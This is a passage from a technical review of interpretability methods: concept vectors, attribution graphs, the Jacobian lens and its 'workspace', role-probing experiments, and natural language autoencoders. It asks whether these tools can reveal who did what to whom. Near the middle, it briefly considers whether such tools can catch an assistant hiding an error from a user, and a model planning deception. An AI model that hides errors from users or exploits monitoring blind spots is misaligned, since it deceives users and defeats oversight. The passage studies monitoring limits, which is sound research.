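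Concept vectors may also fail to reveal how one concept is built from others. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) tested this on mathematical structures such as groups. A structure's vector was barely closer to a combination of its ingredients' vectors than to a combination of other concepts' vectors. The same relation, such as going from a group to a quotient group, moved different vectors in only weakly aligned directions. These measurements could miss composition that isn't linear.

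Only one of these experiments varied who did what. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". An autoencoder trained on the last token's activations had features for particular names that responded far more strongly when the person was the recipient than when they were the giver. But the recipient's name is also the correct next word, so such a feature may only indicate that the model is about to output "Mary". The model still completed 98% of the prompts correctly with fifteen of these features switched off at once, so it hardly depended on them.

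### What attribution graphs leave out

Unlike a list of features, an attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others and to the answer. Šekrst and Geld describe one for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. A "Texas" feature becomes active before Claude answers "Austin", and replacing it with a "California" feature changes the answer to "Sacramento".

Such graphs treat the network as linear for one particular text. As Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, attention is linear only if its weights stay fixed. A feature with strength f and direction d at token j then contributes

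αᵢⱼ f W d

to token i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The graph takes this weight as given.

Fixing the attention weights leaves out the most important step in binding. In the text that pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, a graph for a question about Bob would show "Thailand" leading to "Bangkok", but not why the model attended to "Thailand" rather than "France". The matching IDs influence the answer through the attention weights, which the graph holds fixed.

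To include it, one would have to explain the attention scores as well. A score is the inner product of two transformed activations, so if each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σₘₙ fₘ gₙ (W_Q dₘ) · (W_K dₙ)

Here fₘ is the strength of a feature at the later token and gₙ is the strength of a feature at the earlier token. If the model matches IDs, the pair of Bob's two IDs should add much more to the score of "Thailand" than any pair of IDs adds to the score of "France". Researchers could then find a binding without specifying it in advance, provided the autoencoder had learned features for the IDs.

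### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, developed a cheaper tool called the Jacobian lens. For every token in the model's vocabulary, it has a direction that makes the model more likely to say that token, either immediately or later. To find these directions, the researchers calculate how a tiny change to an activation h would change the final layer's vectors at the same position and all later ones. They average the result over many positions in a thousand texts:

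J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying an activation by J and then applying the model's final step gives a score for every token, and the reader sees the highest-scoring ones. By default, the calculation includes how changing the activation affects attention weights, but holding the weights fixed gave similar results.

The lens can reveal words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens's list included "spider". Exchanging the "spider" direction for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same exchange of "France" for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

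Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at any time. They call the combinations of such small sets of directions the J-space, and argue that it works as a workspace, holding the concepts that the model can report and reason with. The workspace part never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation in activations. Yet on questions that required an intermediate step, exchanging only the workspace part of a concept's vector redirected the answer in 61% of trials, while exchanging the much larger remainder redirected it in 28%.

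The model doesn't use the workspace for everything. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Anthropic lists correct grammar among the abilities that don't involve the workspace. Working out who did what to whom may also happen automatically, outside the workspace.

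Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. They leave open whether the workspace has further structure that the lens can't detect.

### Looking for roles in the workspace

Dawlah and colleagues tested this on three models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT, the only one trained to follow instructions. Their sentences paired a doctor with a nurse, a teacher with a student and a driver with a passenger. They isolated the workspace part of an activation by finding up to sixteen lens directions that together approximated it well. Linear probes then had to say whether a noun was the agent or the patient, using the activation at the end of the sentence. Guessing would give 50%:

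| What the probe read | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| The activation without its workspace part | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| A random subspace of the same size | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| The workspace part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Almost all the readable information about roles is outside the workspace. Probes that could multiply numbers together did no better on the workspace part. The comparison with a random subspace is slightly uneven because the lens directions varied between sentences, which makes a linear probe's task harder, while the random directions stayed the same. But that can hardly explain the gap of about 40 points between the workspace and the whole activation. The top lens words included grammatical terms such as "noun" and "Passive", so the lens may show that a sentence is passive without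 showing who did what.

The near-perfect scores apply only to the noun pairs used to train the probes. When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs and tested them on the third, accuracy on the whole activation at the end of the sentence fell to 28%, well below chance. They attribute this to the set-up of the test, because every part of the activation gave a similar result.

At the noun, the probes transferred a little better, scoring 59% to 64% on the whole activation and 51% to 52% on the workspace part. Probes on a random subspace of Qwen's activations scored 71%, although a subspace can't contain more information than the whole. The probes on the whole activation had therefore probably learned something specific to the training nouns. They had only two pairs to learn from, so the poor transfer doesn't rule out a general code for roles. But with such poor transfer, these results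 support only the first test of recovery, that roles are decodable, and not the third, that the code is systematic.

### Trying to change the roles

Dawlah and colleagues also tried to change the roles by pushing activations along a chosen direction. For the doctor, this was the direction that most increased the odds of answering "doctor" to a question such as "Who treated someone?" On Gemma-3-12B, pushing along the chosen direction raised the log-odds of the chosen noun by 0.94, and pushing the opposite way lowered them by 0.99. Pushing in a random direction had almost no effect.

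Such a push could make the word "doctor" more likely without changing the model's record of who treated whom. If the push did change the roles, its effect should depend on the sentence. Pushing the doctor towards being the agent should matter more in "The nurse treated the doctor" than in "The doctor treated the nurse", where the doctor is already the agent. Dawlah and colleagues found that the effect depended on the sentence no more than it did when they used a direction fitted to a noun absent from the sentence.

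This negative result is weak because their editing method failed a separate check of its strength. Swapping one noun for another in the workspace, such as "doctor" for "nurse", should have made the model more likely to say the new noun. The probability changed by less than 0.005 in all three models, well short of the 0.05 the researchers had required. Dawlah and colleagues' edits may have had so little effect because they changed a single layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues made successful swaps across many layers and at every token.

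Removing part of the workspace harmed binding in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Deleting the ten most active lens directions at the noun cut accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but accuracy on a control question about which person matched a description of a profession was still 92%. Deleting random directions did almost no damage specific to binding, and the result held for three versions of the lens.

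On Qwen, the same deletion lowered accuracy on roles by only about two percentage points. On Gemma-3-12B, accuracy on roles fell from 88% to 74%, but accuracy on the control question also fell, so that result is inconclusive. Gemma-3-27B-IT differs from the smaller Gemma in both size and training, and the experiment can't show which difference matters. The damage also doesn't prove that its workspace contains the roles, since later layers might need other information in the workspace to compute them.

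A lens readout probably couldn't distinguish "The assistant is hiding the error from the user" from "The user is hiding the error from the assistant". It can still help reviewers choose which transcripts to review, one of the uses Gurnee and colleagues propose, but they would then have to read the transcript to find out who is hiding the error.

Roles might enter the workspace when the task makes them relevant. In one of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the model was asked, before reading a passage, either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. The next word had to be an adjective, and the model got this right in both cases, but words for "adjective" appeared in the lens only when it had to name the part of speech.

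Dawlah and colleagues asked about roles after the sentence, too late to affect the activations their probes read. Putting the question before the sentence would be an easy variation. A model planning to deceive someone might also represent the roles in its own plan differently from those in a sentence about a nurse, but their experiments didn't test this.

### Tools that write sentences

A tool that describes activations in sentences could in principle show who did what. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one from two language models. The verbalizer takes an activation h in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a vector ĥ. Training minimizes the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖². Both models are first trained on summaries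 of text written by Claude, which helps keep the descriptions readable. The finished tools recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

The descriptions can be linked to the model's behavior. When Claude was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to Claude's activation. This changed the ending of the rhyme in about half of the attempts.

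But the descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions are usually right about the general theme but less reliable about specifics. For instance, a description of a text about a dynasty may mention a king who isn't in the text. Swapping the roles in a sentence is the same kind of error, because "The nurse treated the doctor" has the same theme as "The doctor treated the nurse".

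Training may do little to correct such errors. Šekrst and Geld argue that a successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the description is true. If roles account for little of the variation in an activation, reversing them in the verbalizer's description would worsen the reconstruction only slightly.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that after the first 100 training steps, descriptions became less informative about the methods a model used in mathematics problems and about the period in which a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims near the end of training made descriptions more accurate. This might also reduce role errors, if the judge that checks the claims can detect such errors.

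No one seems to have tested these tools directly on role reversals yet. Bazzani and Mossing's tests cover hidden knowledge, misleading hints, fabricated results, secret words, mathematics and artificially injected concepts. Dawlah and colleagues propose running natural language autoencoders on Gemma-3-27B-IT to see whether they miss roles as the lens does.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) may have the closest existing test, which uses word analogies. It combines the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checks whether the description mentions the fourth word, "queen". With Llama-3.3-70B, the fourth word appeared 87% of the time at one position, though the third appeared 75% of the time. The descriptions depended on whether a word's activation had been added or subtracted, which a list of concepts wouldn't show,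 but the test doesn't involve agents and patients.

Binding IDs could be especially hard for these tools to describe. The original version receives the activation at a single token, and the activation at "Thailand" may identify Bob only by an ID. Bazzani and Mossing also trained a version on averages of activations from up to 256 tokens so that one description could cover a long passage, but averaging could make the problem worse. Under Feng and Steinhardt's simple formula, the text about Alice and Bob contains the same word vectors and ID vectors no matter who lives in which country, so its average would be nearly the same either way.

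A good test would use sentences that are equally plausible with the roles swapped, since a verbalizer could otherwise guess that the doctor treated the patient. A verbalizer can also achieve a good reconstruction by repeating the original text, as Bazzani and Mossing note, and it would then get the roles right whether or not the model had worked them out. To get around this, researchers could use Feng and Steinhardt's edits to exchange the IDs of France and Thailand, so that the model treats Alice as living in Thailand although the text places her in France. They could then check which country the description gives for her.
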